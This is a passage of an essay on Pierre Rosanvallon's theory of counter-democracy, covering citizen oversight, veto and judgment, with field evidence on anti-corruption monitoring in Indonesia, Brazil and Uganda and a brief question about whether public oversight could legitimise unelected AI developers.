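# Counter-democracy: oversight, veto and judgment as powers of citizens, and whether they can make AI developers legitimate

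## What Rosanvallon means by counter-democracy

Counter-democracy is a term in political theory for the ways citizens act, alongside elections and between them, on their distrust of the people who govern them. Citizens watch officials, block their decisions and judge their conduct. The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon coined the term in *La Contre-démocratie* (2006), which he also presented as a series of lectures at Cambridge that year. Arthur Goldhammer's English translation, *Counter-Democracy: Politics in an Age of Distrust*, followed in 2008.

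Rosanvallon, born in 1948, came to the subject through activism. He advised the CFDT, a French trade union, from 1969 and turned to academic work only in 1978, according to the Collège de France's short biography, *Pierre Rosanvallon*. The Collège elected him to a chair in the modern and contemporary history of politics in 2001, according to the British Academy's *Pierre Rosanvallon FBA*. Three of his earlier books, published between 1992 and 2000, trace the history of voting, representation and popular sovereignty in France. *Counter-Democracy* deals with what citizens do when voting has not been enough.

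### Legitimacy and trust

In the usual theory of representative government, an election gives the winner the right to govern and shows that the public has confidence in the winner. Rosanvallon separates the two in *Counter-Democracy*. Legitimacy, as he uses the word here, is a legal and procedural fact, and whoever wins the vote has it in full until the term ends. (Later in the book he allows for two further kinds of legitimacy, which do not come from voting.) Trust is a belief about how the winner will behave, and the winner can lose it within weeks while keeping the legal right to govern.

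Rosanvallon gives trust three functions. It widens legitimacy by adding to the election result a judgment that the winner is honest and cares about the common good. It extends that wider legitimacy over time, because trusting someone involves a guess about their future conduct, an idea he borrows from the sociologist Georg Simmel. It also saves effort, since residents who trust their mayor do not ask to see the invoices, and a city with many such residents needs fewer auditors. Rosanvallon describes this combination with a phrase from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who called trust an "invisible institution". He returned to the idea in *Les institutions invisibles* (2024), a book on authority, trust and legitimacy.

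Rosanvallon thinks a gap between legitimacy and trust is the normal condition of democracies and the brief honeymoon after an election is the exception. He finds this gap already in the Agreement of the Free People of England, a 1649 manifesto that demands universal suffrage and trial by jury but also warns that special interests may capture the new representatives. Some reformers responded to the gap by trying to improve elections, with more frequent votes or forms of direct democracy. Others built formal and informal checks and counter-powers to make use of distrust. Historians had studied the improvement of elections at length but had treated organised distrust only piecemeal, as individual revolts or protest movements. Rosanvallon claims that these pieces belong to one system.

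### Liberal and democratic distrust

Rosanvallon sets aside an older and better-known defence of distrust in government, which he calls liberal. James Madison, during the debates over the American constitution, wanted to prevent power from concentrating in any one place, even if that made the government weak. Benjamin Constant, writing in France after the Terror, went further. He had seen voters, in a mood of universal trust, elect respected men who then let murderous groups organise. He concluded that confidence in the people's choices needed limits too, and wrote that every good constitution "is an act of distrust". Liberal distrust therefore applies to the power of the public as well as that of ministers, and it often accompanied doubts about universal suffrage.

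Democratic distrust, the subject of the book, aims instead to hold elected officials to their promises and keep pressure on them to serve the common good. If a mayor promised five hundred new homes and has built none, a liberal of Constant's kind has little to object to, since the mayor has encroached on nobody, but a democratic distruster has good reason to object and may want the city government to do more. In practice the same device can serve either purpose. An audit office, for example, restrains spending and also exposes broken promises. The two kinds of distrust therefore differ more in their motives than in the institutions they use.

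### The definition

Rosanvallon defines counter-democracy as a form of democracy that supports electoral democracy "as a kind of buttress". Its powers are indirect and spread through society. Because they operate all the time, while elections happen every few years, he describes a durable democracy of distrust alongside the episodic democracy of the ballot.

The English translation uses "reinforces" to describe what counter-democracy does to the other form of democracy, which is gentler than the French. In *Histoire moderne et contemporaine du politique*, his summary of the lecture course behind the book, Rosanvallon (2007) describes counter-democracy as the form of democracy that *contrarie l'autre* (thwarts or works against the other), and a few lines later calls it the other's *contrefort*, or buttress. Julie Alev Dilmaç quotes the harsher phrase from the French edition in her review,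 *La démocratie face à elle-même*, but warns that the book's title can still mislead readers. A buttress holds a wall up by pushing against it. Counter-democracy likewise supports the other form by opposing it, and a reader who has only "reinforces" may miss the opposition. Rosanvallon also concedes that distrust can contradict democracy as well as strengthen it.

"Indirect" also has a fairly exact meaning. Counter-democratic powers are visible in their effects on officeholders, and the citizens who use them need no office and often no constitutional authority. Some of these powers are older than elections. Medieval writers set out a right to resist tyrants long before anyone proposed that the people should choose their rulers, so Rosanvallon rejects the account in which democracy begins with the vote and gradually acquires its checks.

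### Watchdogs, veto-wielders and judges

In the original democratic contract, the people acted only as voters. Rosanvallon adds three roles for them, as watchdogs, veto-wielders and judges, with the respective powers of oversight, prevention and judgment. To see how these powers differ, suppose a city council, three years before the next election, signs a thirty-year contract with a private company to build and run a waste incinerator.

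For Rosanvallon, oversight includes vigilance, denunciation and evaluation. A residents' association practises vigilance when it reads the council's minutes and asks for the contract. A local newspaper practises denunciation when it reports that the councillor who ran the tender used to work for the winning company. An engineer at the university practises evaluation by comparing the promised emissions with those of the company's existing plants and giving the plan a poor mark. None of them can cancel the contract, but they can damage reputations, which gives officials who value theirs a reason to respond. This kind of oversight developed partly because a more direct method had failed. Early democrats hoped to bind representatives with written instructions from their voters, known as the imperative mandate, but gave it up because a representative who may not change his mind cannot take part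 in a real debate. The French revolutionaries of 1789 turned instead to watching their representatives, which they called *surveillance*.

Prevention begins when opponents of the incinerator try to stop it. Homeowners near the site fear for the value of their houses, an environmental group wants the money spent on recycling, and a taxpayers' league thinks the project is too expensive. They could never write a waste policy together, but they can march together, and after some months the council withdraws the contract. Rosanvallon gives two reasons why this sort of power has grown. Negative coalitions are easier to assemble than positive majorities, because their members need to agree only on the refusal. It is also easy to see when a refusal has succeeded. The contract is gone, whereas people could argue for years over whether pressure for "better waste management" had achieved anything. Rosanvallon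 calls this popular power to refuse "negative sovereignty".

Judgment differs from both because each side must produce evidence and answer the other's, and the process ends in a verdict. In the incinerator case, a rival bidder sues, and a court has to decide whether the councillor's old job corrupted the tender. The verdict can matter even though the council has already backed down, because the withdrawal settled what would happen to the incinerator but not who had done wrong. Rosanvallon links the appeal of trials to governments becoming less responsive to citizens. People who no longer expect officials to listen want them at least to answer for what they did. Courts are the obvious place for this, though a public inquiry can do some of it too.

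After all this, the city still has no plan for its rubbish. This is an example of what Rosanvallon calls the unpolitical, meaning democratic activity that yields no shared view of a common problem. The mayor also remains in office, and none of the objectors wanted the post.

### Why distrust has grown

Rosanvallon names three causes of what he calls a society of distrust. He takes the scientific one from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Since the 1960s people have come to associate new technology more with risk than with progress, but they need specialists to assess the risks, including specialists who failed to foresee the last disaster. So they must keep relying on experts while finding new ways to check them. This is probably the strongest of the three arguments, because it explains why people would monitor those they distrust and not simply withdraw.

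The economic cause is the decline of forecasting. The French parliament once voted on the growth rate it wanted for the next five years, a practice that already looked absurd when Rosanvallon was writing. The link with trust is hard to see in the English text, since a poor forecast is not a broken promise. It is clearer in the French course summary, where Rosanvallon treats trust as a kind of knowledge that lets people form hypotheses about future behaviour, so a less predictable economy gives them less basis for trust. Even so, this explains uncertainty better than it explains suspicion of particular leaders.

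As evidence for the social cause, Rosanvallon cites international surveys from around 2000. Only 2.8 percent of Brazilians agreed that most people can be trusted, against 66.5 percent of Danes and 22.2 percent of the French, and Brazil also had the highest level of political distrust. He infers that people who know fewer of their fellow citizens trust them less and also trust governments less. The comparison fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if Brazilians had become wary of one another because of corrupt government. A comparison of countries at one date also cannot show that distrust rose over time.

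### The passive citizen

Rosanvallon argues that citizenship has changed form, and that the apathetic modern citizen many writers infer from falling turnout is a myth. He accepts that voting and confidence in institutions have declined, but points to the number of people who strike, demonstrate, sign petitions and join advocacy groups. He divides participation into expressing a view, joining with others, and intervening to get a result. Voting used to do all three at once, and citizens now do them separately and by other means.

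This answers the charge of apathy but doesn't address equality. Every adult has one vote, but no comparable rule distributes the time, money and legal skill that methods other than voting demand. Heidenreich (2016), in *Die Organisation des Politischen*, notes that a small elite, such as civil rights lawyers, often does the work of judgment in particular. The citizens who use these methods may therefore not be the ones who were called passive.

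### Keane's monitory democracy

The Australian political theorist John Keane has a similar idea, which he calls monitory democracy, from the Latin for "to warn". In an extract from his *Shortest History of Democracy* published by ThePrint, he defines it by the rapid growth of bodies outside parliament that scrutinise power, from South Africa's truth and reconciliation forums to South Korean engineering students who inspect city bridges. He counts more than a hundred new types of institution and dates the change from 1945 (University of Sydney, 2020), whereas Rosanvallon thinks organised distrust has accompanied democracy from the start. Heidenreich identifies two more differences. Keane's monitors work across borders, while Rosanvallon's examples mostly stay inside one state or the European Union. Keane also treats new media as a cause of monitoring, while Rosanvallon sees them chiefly as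 a tool for it. Keane includes corporations among the powers to be watched, but Rosanvallon's definition refers to elected officials and their promises and does not obviously cover corporations. *Democracy as the Rule of Nobody! Does It Make Sense Today?* (Kursar, 2012) recounts the philosopher John Gray's objection that too much monitoring would paralyse government, which applies about as well to the people who wield vetoes in Rosanvallon's account.

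### AI developers and popular authorship

An AI developer is an organisation, usually a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains large AI models. These models are programs that answer questions, write text and software, and carry out tasks for users. Training gives a model priorities and limits, such as which requests it refuses, whose instructions it puts first when instructions conflict, and how it handles questions that divide the public. These are its model values, and developers often set them out in a published document.

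No electorate chose the people who write such documents. One remedy would be popular authorship, in which the public supplies the values through votes, consultation or its expressed preferences, but there are reasons to doubt that the public has done this or could do it independently of the models. Rosanvallon's theory suggests a fallback, because people who did not write a rule can still watch, block and judge those who did. But his theory assumes a government that has already won the right to rule in an election, and AI developers have not been elected.

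## Oversight: how watching, exposing and grading restrain the powerful

The residents, the newspaper and the engineer in the incinerator case have no authority over the council, so they can change its conduct only indirectly. Someone has to notice a fact, other people have to hear about it and care, and some of them have to be able to deprive the councillors of votes, money or standing. Councillors who expect this may behave well to avoid it. Rosanvallon's three forms of oversight (vigilance, denunciation and evaluation) rely on this process in different ways. He writes about them as a historian and mostly assumes that the process works. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of it in field experiments, by introducing monitoring in randomly chosen places and comparing them with the rest.

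### Vigilance

Vigilance is steady attention to what a government does. It produces nothing by itself, but Rosanvallon counts it as a form of action because officials who know they are being watched have fewer options. The Cercle Social, a political club in revolutionary Paris, argued in 1790 that vigilance was the one part of sovereignty individuals could exercise without representatives. Anyone could read a newspaper and object. The revolutionaries' word for it, *surveillance*, now suggests the state watching its subjects, largely because of Michel Foucault's work. Rosanvallon means the reverse, in which society uses similar techniques on the state.

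Rosanvallon distinguishes civic vigilance from regulatory vigilance. Civic vigilance is older and more openly political. Newspapers, unions and associations raise the alarm in a crisis, and people sign petitions or go on strike. Regulatory vigilance is quieter and constant. Pollsters, expert commissions and journalists comment on every area of policy, from hospitals to road building, and officials adjust to what they hear. Rosanvallon borrows the political scientist Christopher Wlezien's comparison of the public to a thermostat.

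Regulatory vigilance works mainly through the political agenda. Research on the media suggests that journalists can do little to change people's basic beliefs but have a good deal of influence over which subjects people argue about. A minister who would rather talk about tax has to talk about waiting lists if everybody else is doing so. Rosanvallon concludes that vigilance is more effective than many formal kinds of participation. His evidence doesn't fully support this, since waiting lists can stay at the top of the agenda for years and still get longer.

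Rosanvallon uses a 1984 article on the United States Congress, by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, to explain why scattered citizens might do better than professional inspectors. The article contrasts two ways of overseeing an agency. In a "police patrol", officials carry out inspections whether or not anyone has complained. In a "fire alarm" system, the authorities respond when members of the public report trouble. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that alarms might well achieve more, because the whole community can notice problems, while patrols spend much of their time where nothing is wrong.

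The comparison depends on someone having the power to respond. Congress can rewrite an agency's powers or cut its budget when an alarm goes off, but the citizens in Rosanvallon's account often raise the alarm without knowing whether anyone will act. An alarm also needs a person who can see the problem and who thinks it is his or her business to report it. Both conditions matter a great deal in the experiments.

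### Denunciation

To denounce originally meant simply to make known. The Club des Cordeliers, another revolutionary society, said one of its main purposes was to denounce official abuses before "the court of public opinion". The practice was also abused from the start. Jean-Paul Marat's newspaper printed daily lists of supposed enemies of the country, and under the Terror informing on traitors became a public duty. Rosanvallon regards these as pathological versions of a more ordinary practice, which faded in the nineteenth century while people fought for the vote and then survived mostly as scandal. American magazine journalists revived it in the early 1900s. Lincoln Steffens, whose *The Shame of the Cities* (1904) exposed municipal corruption, wrote about it in a Protestant sermon's terms of sin, guilt and salvation.

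Exposure has at least two effects besides stopping the abuse. It shapes the agenda, as when the American muckrakers supplied the Progressive movement with many of its causes. It also strengthens norms. Sociologists and anthropologists from Émile Durkheim to Max Gluckman have argued that a community reaffirms a rule when it condemns someone for breaking it. Even a hypocritical defence helps reaffirm the rule, since a politician who has taken bribes will usually respond to the accusation by condemning bribery.

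Oversight most directly affects reputation. Rosanvallon argues that reputation became more valuable to politicians as parties lost their hold. Voters who chose a candidate for the party label could count on the party to discipline him. Without that guarantee, they have to decide whether the candidate himself is trustworthy, mostly from his record. Rosanvallon finds some support in how the left used to treat scandals. Marxist historians played them down because they thought the problem was capitalism itself rather than a few crooked bankers. One of them wrote of the Panama affair, a corruption scandal in late nineteenth-century France, that regimes die of their contradictions and never of scandal. As fewer people thought this way, the conduct of individuals came to matter more. Rosanvallon therefore attributes the growing number of political "affairs" to the public's greater sensitivity rather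 than to an increase in corruption among politicians.

Economists treat reputation as a kind of capital, which takes a long time to build and is worth more over the years than its owner could gain by cheating once. This helps explain how the possibility of exposure can restrain someone. It also implies a limit that Rosanvallon does not dwell on. People fear for their reputation if they will need it later and if those who think badly of them can withhold something they want. A mayor in his final term has less to fear than one seeking re-election.

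Denunciation can also punish conduct that breaks no law. Hervé Gaymard, the French finance minister, had to resign in February 2005 after the media revealed that his perks of office included a 600-square-metre apartment, which many people thought scandalously lavish. Rosanvallon warns that if the public judges conduct by what it finds abnormal, the pressure to conform that Alexis de Tocqueville saw in democratic manners becomes a force in politics as well.

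### Evaluation

Evaluation tests competence more than honesty. An expert measures how well a policy or agency performs, often in numbers, and reports a mark. States have long evaluated themselves. The Normans had a court of accounts in the early Middle Ages, and William Gladstone set up Britain's Exchequer and Audit Department in 1866. Since about 1970, governments have created many agencies to assess their own reforms. Rosanvallon thinks that citizens have joined in because they are better educated, can get technical information, and know things about a policy's local results that a distant ministry does not. He says officials have become like pupils whom the people they govern are always marking.

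His main example outside government is Transparency International, which regularly rates countries for corruption. He compares its ratings to the bond ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Large financial institutions may be less willing to lend to a government with a poor rating, and a government that works with the organisation on reforms can expect various rewards. In extreme cases, he writes, a low rating can hurt a government almost as much as losing an election. The mechanism is plausible, but he gives no case in which it happened. Lenders also have other ways to learn that a government is corrupt, so it is hard to know how much the rating adds.

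Bankers do the punishing in this example, which raises an objection from the political scientist Philippe Schmitter. Rosanvallon's cases of evaluation are mostly accounting agencies, benchmarking exercises and internal review boards, and Schmitter cannot see what is democratic about them unless they eventually make citizens more aware and move them to intervene. Rosanvallon's own history partly supports Schmitter, because it shows evaluation limiting power in an undemocratic state. Under the Ming dynasty, which had no representation of any kind, Chinese officials underwent a "great evaluation" every three years, and some of the censors used it to challenge imperial policy.

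The objection seems right that expert evaluation is not democratic in itself. But such evaluation can become part of a democratic process if the results are public, people without training can understand them, and they reach someone who can act on them. An audit report may meet these conditions if a local radio station reads it out before an election, but it meets none of them if it stays in a ministry's filing cabinet. Brazil later offered a good opportunity to test this.

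### Who does the watching

In the medieval towns of Auvergne, guilds insisted that auditors from outside the ruling circle examine the town's accounts. Rosanvallon suspects that residents began to think of themselves as citizens through such checking, before they imagined sharing in government. Parliaments later claimed most of the work of oversight. John Stuart Mill thought an assembly was unfit to govern and that its proper job was "to watch and control the government". From the 1970s, as parliaments declined, a wider range of watchers took over part of this role.

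Rosanvallon calls the media the routine form of democratic oversight and campaign groups its activist form. Unlike trade unions, the newer campaign groups have donors and sympathisers more than members, and they do not negotiate on anyone's behalf. Many employ their own experts to argue with the government's experts. In France they have begun calling themselves *observatoires*, where an earlier generation would have formed a "defence committee". Rosanvallon thought the internet's real political use was also oversight, because it let anyone comment on and grade what others did, as customers were already doing on bookshops' websites. He thought enthusiasts for online voting had missed this.

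Other watchers belong to the state but are somewhat removed from the officials they check. Britain set up a Police Complaints Authority in 1984. France followed in 2000 with a national commission on the ethics of the security forces, which could investigate complaints and had to report every year on what came of each recommendation it made. Internal auditors and inspectors are the closest to power. One survey counted about thirty-five such bodies within British government.

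During the French debate on the commission, one deputy complained that creating it would mean admitting that the courts, the police, parliament and the government had all failed. Rosanvallon more or less accepts this, but he thinks that some failure is permanent and that institutions should plan for it. The parliamentary report on the bill gave a more specific reason for wanting outsiders. People suspect internal monitors of protecting their own organisation, and this suspicion makes the monitors less effective even when it is unfair.

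An organisation's findings about itself are hard to trust mainly when they are favourable. People tend to believe a police force's own inspectors when they find misconduct, because the inspectors had reason to keep quiet. But when they clear an officer, the public cannot tell an honest clearance from a cover-up. An outside body has less to gain from clearing anyone, so its clearances are more credible. That advantage depends on how independent the body is (law-enforcement agencies helped to nominate the members of the French commission), and outsiders usually know less about the organisation than its own staff do. Independence also does not give a newspaper or a commission a mandate from the public.

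### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

The economist Benjamin Olken set up something close to a contest between police patrols and fire alarms, which he describes in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). He worked with a national programme that gave Indonesian villages money to surface their dirt roads, and his sample covered 608 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. A village team bought the materials and hired the workers, and it had to explain its spending at an open meeting before it could receive each further instalment. Out of an adult population of about 2,500, only thirty to fifty people normally came, most of them from the village elite.

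For the patrol, Olken arranged for 283 of the villages to hear before construction started that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project, instead of the usual chance of about 4 percent. The auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. For the alarm, he had helpers distribute 300 or 500 written invitations to the accountability meetings in 199 villages. This mattered because Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In another 202 villages, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation. Villagers put the completed forms in sealed boxes, and a member of the research staff summarised them at the meeting. A computer assigned the audits separately from the invitations and forms, so some villages had both.

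To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads to measure how much material goes missing without theft. On average, he could not account for about 24 percent of the spending.

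The audits reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 percent of the money for the road to somewhat under 20. For the road alone, the estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and in one version of the analysis it shrinks to about five points. When Olken included the drains and retaining walls built with the roads, the reduction was nine points and held up in every version. It made no difference whether auditors had visited a village during construction or came only after the road was finished. Village officials therefore seem to have responded more to the prospect of an audit than to anything the auditors told them to correct.

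The officials also appear to have shifted some of their profit into a form the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project's head were fourteen percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others. About 30 percent of all households had someone working on it. Olken leans towards the view that nepotism replaced theft, though he admits that an official who wanted a better road might also have hired people he trusted.

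The invitations and comment forms increased participation. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, and about twenty-nine people from outside the elite came to a typical meeting instead of sixteen. People returned around 140 completed forms each time. But the effects were smaller at each later step. Meetings became less than three percentage points more likely to discuss a problem related to corruption. Serious responses, such as demanding the money back or calling for an outside audit, happened at only 3 percent of meetings, and the comment forms raised the chance of one by 1.5 points. Missing spending fell by between 1.5 and three points, which Olken could not distinguish from no change.

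Wages were an exception. The invitations cut the missing share of labour costs by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis, while theft of materials stayed about the same. Officials usually stole wages by persuading villagers to work as volunteers and then charging the project for their labour. A villager who found this out stood to get his own pay back. Stolen gravel, by contrast, leaves everyone with a slightly worse road, and each villager can hope that somebody else will complain. It fits this explanation that the invitations protected wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings. Since materials made up about two-thirds of the cost of a road, the fall in wage theft did little to reduce total losses.

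The comment forms also reduced theft in some villages, but only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did, village elites could steer the forms towards their own supporters, and complaints are of limited use if the people they might accuse decide who can make them.

Olken also compared theft with what villagers believed about it. Their suspicions tracked inflated prices fairly well but bore almost no relation to missing quantities, which accounted for nearly all the missing money. Villagers can find out the price of a sack of cement more easily than they can see how thin the gravel is. This is a problem for Transparency International's index, which relies on perceptions of corruption. If people who walk on a road every day cannot tell how much was stolen when it was built, respondents asked about a whole country may not do much better.

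*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later working paper that builds on the Indonesian experiment, disputes the pessimistic reading of the village meetings. It reports that participation cut missing spending substantially in villages that expected no audit, but had no effect in villages that expected one. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that people stop making an effort to watch when they know that a capable official is watching for them. If so, the small average effect combines villages where participation worked with villages where it was redundant. This fits one of Olken's less certain results, that in audited villages the invitations seemed to push officials from stealing wages to stealing materials. But Gonzalez and colleagues proposed their explanation many years after the experiment, and other researchers would need to find the same pattern elsewhere before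 anyone relied on it.

### Published audits in Brazil

While the Indonesian auditors spoke to a village meeting, the findings in Brazil reached an electorate. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to choose municipalities by public lottery and audit their use of federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors, hired through competitive examinations, spent about ten days in each place. The audit agency sent the full report to prosecutors and the local legislature, among others, and gave a summary to the media. Because the lottery also decided the timing, the reports on some mayors came out before the 2004 municipal elections and others only afterwards.

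In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used this accident of timing. They took 373 municipalities whose first-term mayors could run again, and counted each report's violations involving rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated bills. São Francisco do Conde, for example, paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience, hired another firm to build the road for R$1.8 million, and gave the mayor's family an apartment. Ferraz and Finan then compared mayors with the same number of violations, according to whether voters could have known about them on election day.

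On average, publishing the reports before the election made no significant difference to mayors' chances of re-election, but it helped some mayors and hurt others. A report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance by seven percentage points, a relative drop of about 17 percent, and a report of three lowered it by almost fourteen points. In towns with a local radio station, two violations lowered the chance by eleven points, and a clean report raised it by seventeen.

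Ferraz and Finan infer that voters had already assumed a certain amount of corruption. Voters punished mayors who were more corrupt than expected and rewarded those who were less so. On this evidence, denunciation works by surprising voters, and a report that only confirms what everybody thinks may change very little. The result also partly answers Schmitter's objection, because the auditors were unelected experts and their work still gave voters a new reason to intervene.

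The importance of radio suggests that someone has to carry the findings to the public. Ferraz and Finan had no direct evidence that voters had heard of the reports, but newspapers described how candidates used them. In Viçosa, a small town in Alagoas, the challenger showed the audit on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. The lottery did not decide which towns had a radio station, and those towns may differ from others in many ways. The radio effect survived when Ferraz and Finan allowed for differences in education, population, political competition and other media, so it is fairly credible, though less certain than the effect of the audits themselves. Because they measured votes, their results show that exposure led to punishment at the polls, but not that the next mayor stole less because of it.

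### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

Many programmes have tried a shorter route, in which citizens directly press the people who serve them. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson's 2009 trial in Uganda made this approach famous. The organisers gave communities information about their local clinics and held meetings to discuss it. The effects were large. Infants weighed more, fewer children under five died, and immunisation rates rose. Development agencies were already spending heavily on similar ideas, and the trial gave them a strong reason to continue.

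A decade later, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) set out to repeat the programme as closely as they could. In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, they followed 187 health centres and 7,288 households in sixteen districts. In the communities that received the programme, facilitators presented a report card that compared the clinic with the district average and set out patients' rights. At a typical community meeting, about a hundred people drew up a plan. Clinic staff met separately. The two groups then met and agreed on what each would do, and the facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

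Twenty months after the programme began, citizens in these communities were no more likely to monitor their clinic than citizens elsewhere, and staff felt no more pressure from them. People did not use the clinics more, and average child mortality was the same. The index of treatment quality rose by 0.07 standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect), and patients were slightly more satisfied. Clinics in the programme were also about six percentage points less likely to have run out of key drugs. This could matter because 88 percent of households blamed poor service partly on health workers who sold the clinic's drugs on the side.

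So conduct changed somewhat, but the citizens do not seem to have caused the change. Raffler and colleagues think the programme acted on the staff directly. The staff saw how their clinic compared with others, and they probably felt that someone was watching. The largest improvements were in things that staff controlled themselves, such as giving patients privacy and explaining a diagnosis.

Low publicity may have played a part, because fewer than a fifth of households in the programme's communities had heard of the meetings. But it probably cannot explain the contrast with the earlier trial, since those meetings also reached only a small share of the population. Raffler and colleagues put more weight on the improvement in health between the two trials. Where their first survey had recorded any child deaths, the programme was associated with a significant fall in child mortality. Trials of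 similar programmes in other countries show roughly the same pattern, with stronger effects where health was worse to begin with. Worse initial health would account for the gains in child survival in the 2009 trial, but it does not explain why citizens put pressure on their clinics in that trial and not in the later one.

A patient who finds the medicine cupboard empty has no way to know whether a nurse sold the drugs or the government never delivered them. The report card does not help, because it lists the clinic's results without the reasons for them. The nurse can always blame the ministry, and in a country with a weak state that excuse will often be true. Patients also cannot dismiss her or cut her pay, so a villager might reasonably decide that watching the clinic is not worth the time.

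### Watching without the power to punish

Even the successful audits in Indonesia carried a fairly weak threat. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages they inspected, but these were mostly missing receipts or careless tendering, which would not have supported a prosecution. Close to a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that knew for certain that auditors were coming. The penalties an official could realistically expect were embarrassment at a public meeting, the loss of future projects, and trouble at the next election. The election seems to have mattered a lot, since Olken estimates that the audits cut the missing share to about 6 percent in villages whose head faced one within two years.

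Politicians in Uganda responded in a similar way. Raffler and colleagues cite an experiment by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch, who worked with a Ugandan civil-society organisation that graded local politicians every year and shared some politicians' grades with voters. Those politicians did their jobs better, but only if they held competitive seats, since a politician who was sure to win could ignore a bad grade. Public services did not improve even in the competitive seats, perhaps because local politicians had little control over them.

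Evidence from the clinics hints at the same thing. Government health officials attended some of the community meetings, and where they did, the programme's effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large. Unlike the patients, these officials had formal authority over the staff. The comparison is only suggestive, because Raffler and colleagues had not planned it in advance and the officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have gone to places where the clinic was already improving.

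Watching can have some effect even when nobody can punish. Ugandan health workers improved slightly although their patients had no power over them, and Indonesian labourers recovered wages by turning up to a meeting. But the labourers were defending their own pay, and Raffler and colleagues doubt that improvements like the one in the clinics last once staff realise they won't be penalised.

The person who watches need not be the one who punishes. Brazil's auditors could not remove a mayor, but radio stations and rival candidates publicized their findings, and voters who could not have inspected the accounts themselves voted corrupt mayors out. This is probably the best case for Rosanvallon's view that oversight supports elections, though it also shows how much oversight depends on them. Voters do not always respond this way. Raffler and her co-authors point to a 2019 collection of studies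 by Thad Dunning and others that gives a less hopeful picture of voters' power to punish politicians. Most of this evidence also comes from small places, where the official being watched had an election to lose or a superior to answer to. Where a watchdog's target has neither, the threat to its reputation has to come from someone who can withhold something it needs, such as a lender, a customer or an employee.

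## Prevention: how citizens block decisions they did not make

Montesquieu distinguished the faculty to decide from the faculty to prevent. Deciding means giving orders or correcting someone else's, while preventing is only "the right to nullify a resolution taken by someone else". Rosanvallon builds his account of prevention on this distinction. Auditors and journalists affect officials' reputations and hope that this improves their conduct, whereas prevention acts directly on the decision. A body with this power could cancel a city's incinerator contract the day after the mayor signed it, but could not sign a better one.

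### From resistance to opposition

The medieval writers who defended a right to resist tyrants often repeated a maxim from Roman law, that what concerns everyone must have everyone's approval, but they did not plan to hold a vote. They assumed the people approved if nobody resisted. They spent much of their effort on when subjects might resist or even kill a tyrant, because a tyrant is easier to recognise than a good ruler is to define. Such resistance was a last resort and had no place in ordinary government.

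In 1603 the jurist Johannes Althusius proposed officials called ephors, after the magistrates who checked the kings of Sparta. He wanted the whole people to elect them. They would make sure that the chief magistrate neither neglected his work nor put his own interests first, and they would act as regents between one ruler and the next. Rosanvallon considers Althusius the first thinker to imagine a government and a power of prevention working side by side.

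Eighteenth-century writers preferred the example of the Roman tribunes, any one of whom could stop a measure by saying "veto". Rousseau admired an office that could do nothing but could prevent anything, although he and Montesquieu noted that the tribunes eventually usurped the executive power they were supposed to contain. In 1793 Hérault de Séchelles asked the French revolutionary Convention to create a national jury, with one elected member from each *département*, to protect citizens from their own legislature. The Convention rejected it overwhelmingly because its members believed that the people had a single will, and two elected bodies might disagree about what it was. Robespierre said that the only tribune he could accept was the people themselves. Another deputy, François Robert, saw that citizens with no regular way to stop the legislature could only obey it or rise against it, so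 he asked for "an institution that takes the place of an insurrection".

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte took the idea furthest, in 1796–97. His ephors could suspend the entire government, but they could not pass laws or overturn particular decisions. Nobody could stand for the office, and ephors had to avoid friendship and kinship with members of the executive. Fichte later doubted that the scheme would work, and most historians of ideas forgot it.

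Less formal substitutes developed in the nineteenth century. Working-class Frenchmen won the vote in 1848 but felt that the republic's leaders and prosperity had little to do with them, and Rosanvallon thinks that strikes were their only real political power. Individual rebels such as Henry David Thoreau refused on moral grounds. In parliaments, the opposition gradually became a recognised part of government. François Guizot, a French politician and historian, argued in 1821 that an opposition needs "a system and a future", because it will have to govern if it wins. Britain took this furthest in practice. The Labour opposition's shadow cabinet dates from the 1920s, and the opposition had official status by 1955.

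### From critical to negative sovereignty

Guizot's demand illustrates what Rosanvallon means by critical sovereignty. People who exercise it refuse what the government is doing, but they also have some idea of what should replace it. A socialist who went on strike in 1900 wanted a different society as well as a shorter working day. Rosanvallon claims that this power has since shrunk to negative sovereignty, in which people only refuse. Unions have weakened and class divisions have blurred. Parties no longer offer their voters much vision of the future, and the end of European communism removed the main rival to the existing order. Part of the change is welcome, since fewer dictatorships mean less need for dissidents.

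Rosanvallon finds the same change in elections, which he thinks have become a way to remove people ("deselection") more than to choose them. French voters had thrown out every government since 1981. In the United States, attack advertisements took up an estimated 20 percent of campaign advertising budgets in the early 1980s and 50 percent in the presidential race of 1988. He adds that three of the five American presidents who had sought re-election since 1980 lost, but the correct count is two of five, because he includes Gerald Ford, who lost in 1976. Even a high rate of defeat would not show that voters have stopped choosing. A voter may reject a government because the other party has a better plan for schools, and the result will look the same as if she were merely angry. The claim that refusal once came with a programme and no longer does is plausible for the labour movement, where Rosanvallon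 has the most history to draw on, but he gives rather little evidence that it is true of voters in general.

### Why blocking is easier than building

Rosanvallon argues that refusal has grown because negative coalitions need to agree on less and can see at once whether they have won. These reasons do not depend on the history above and would apply in any society where people disagree about what to do. He puts the first very strongly when he writes that "all rejections are identical", whatever the motive.

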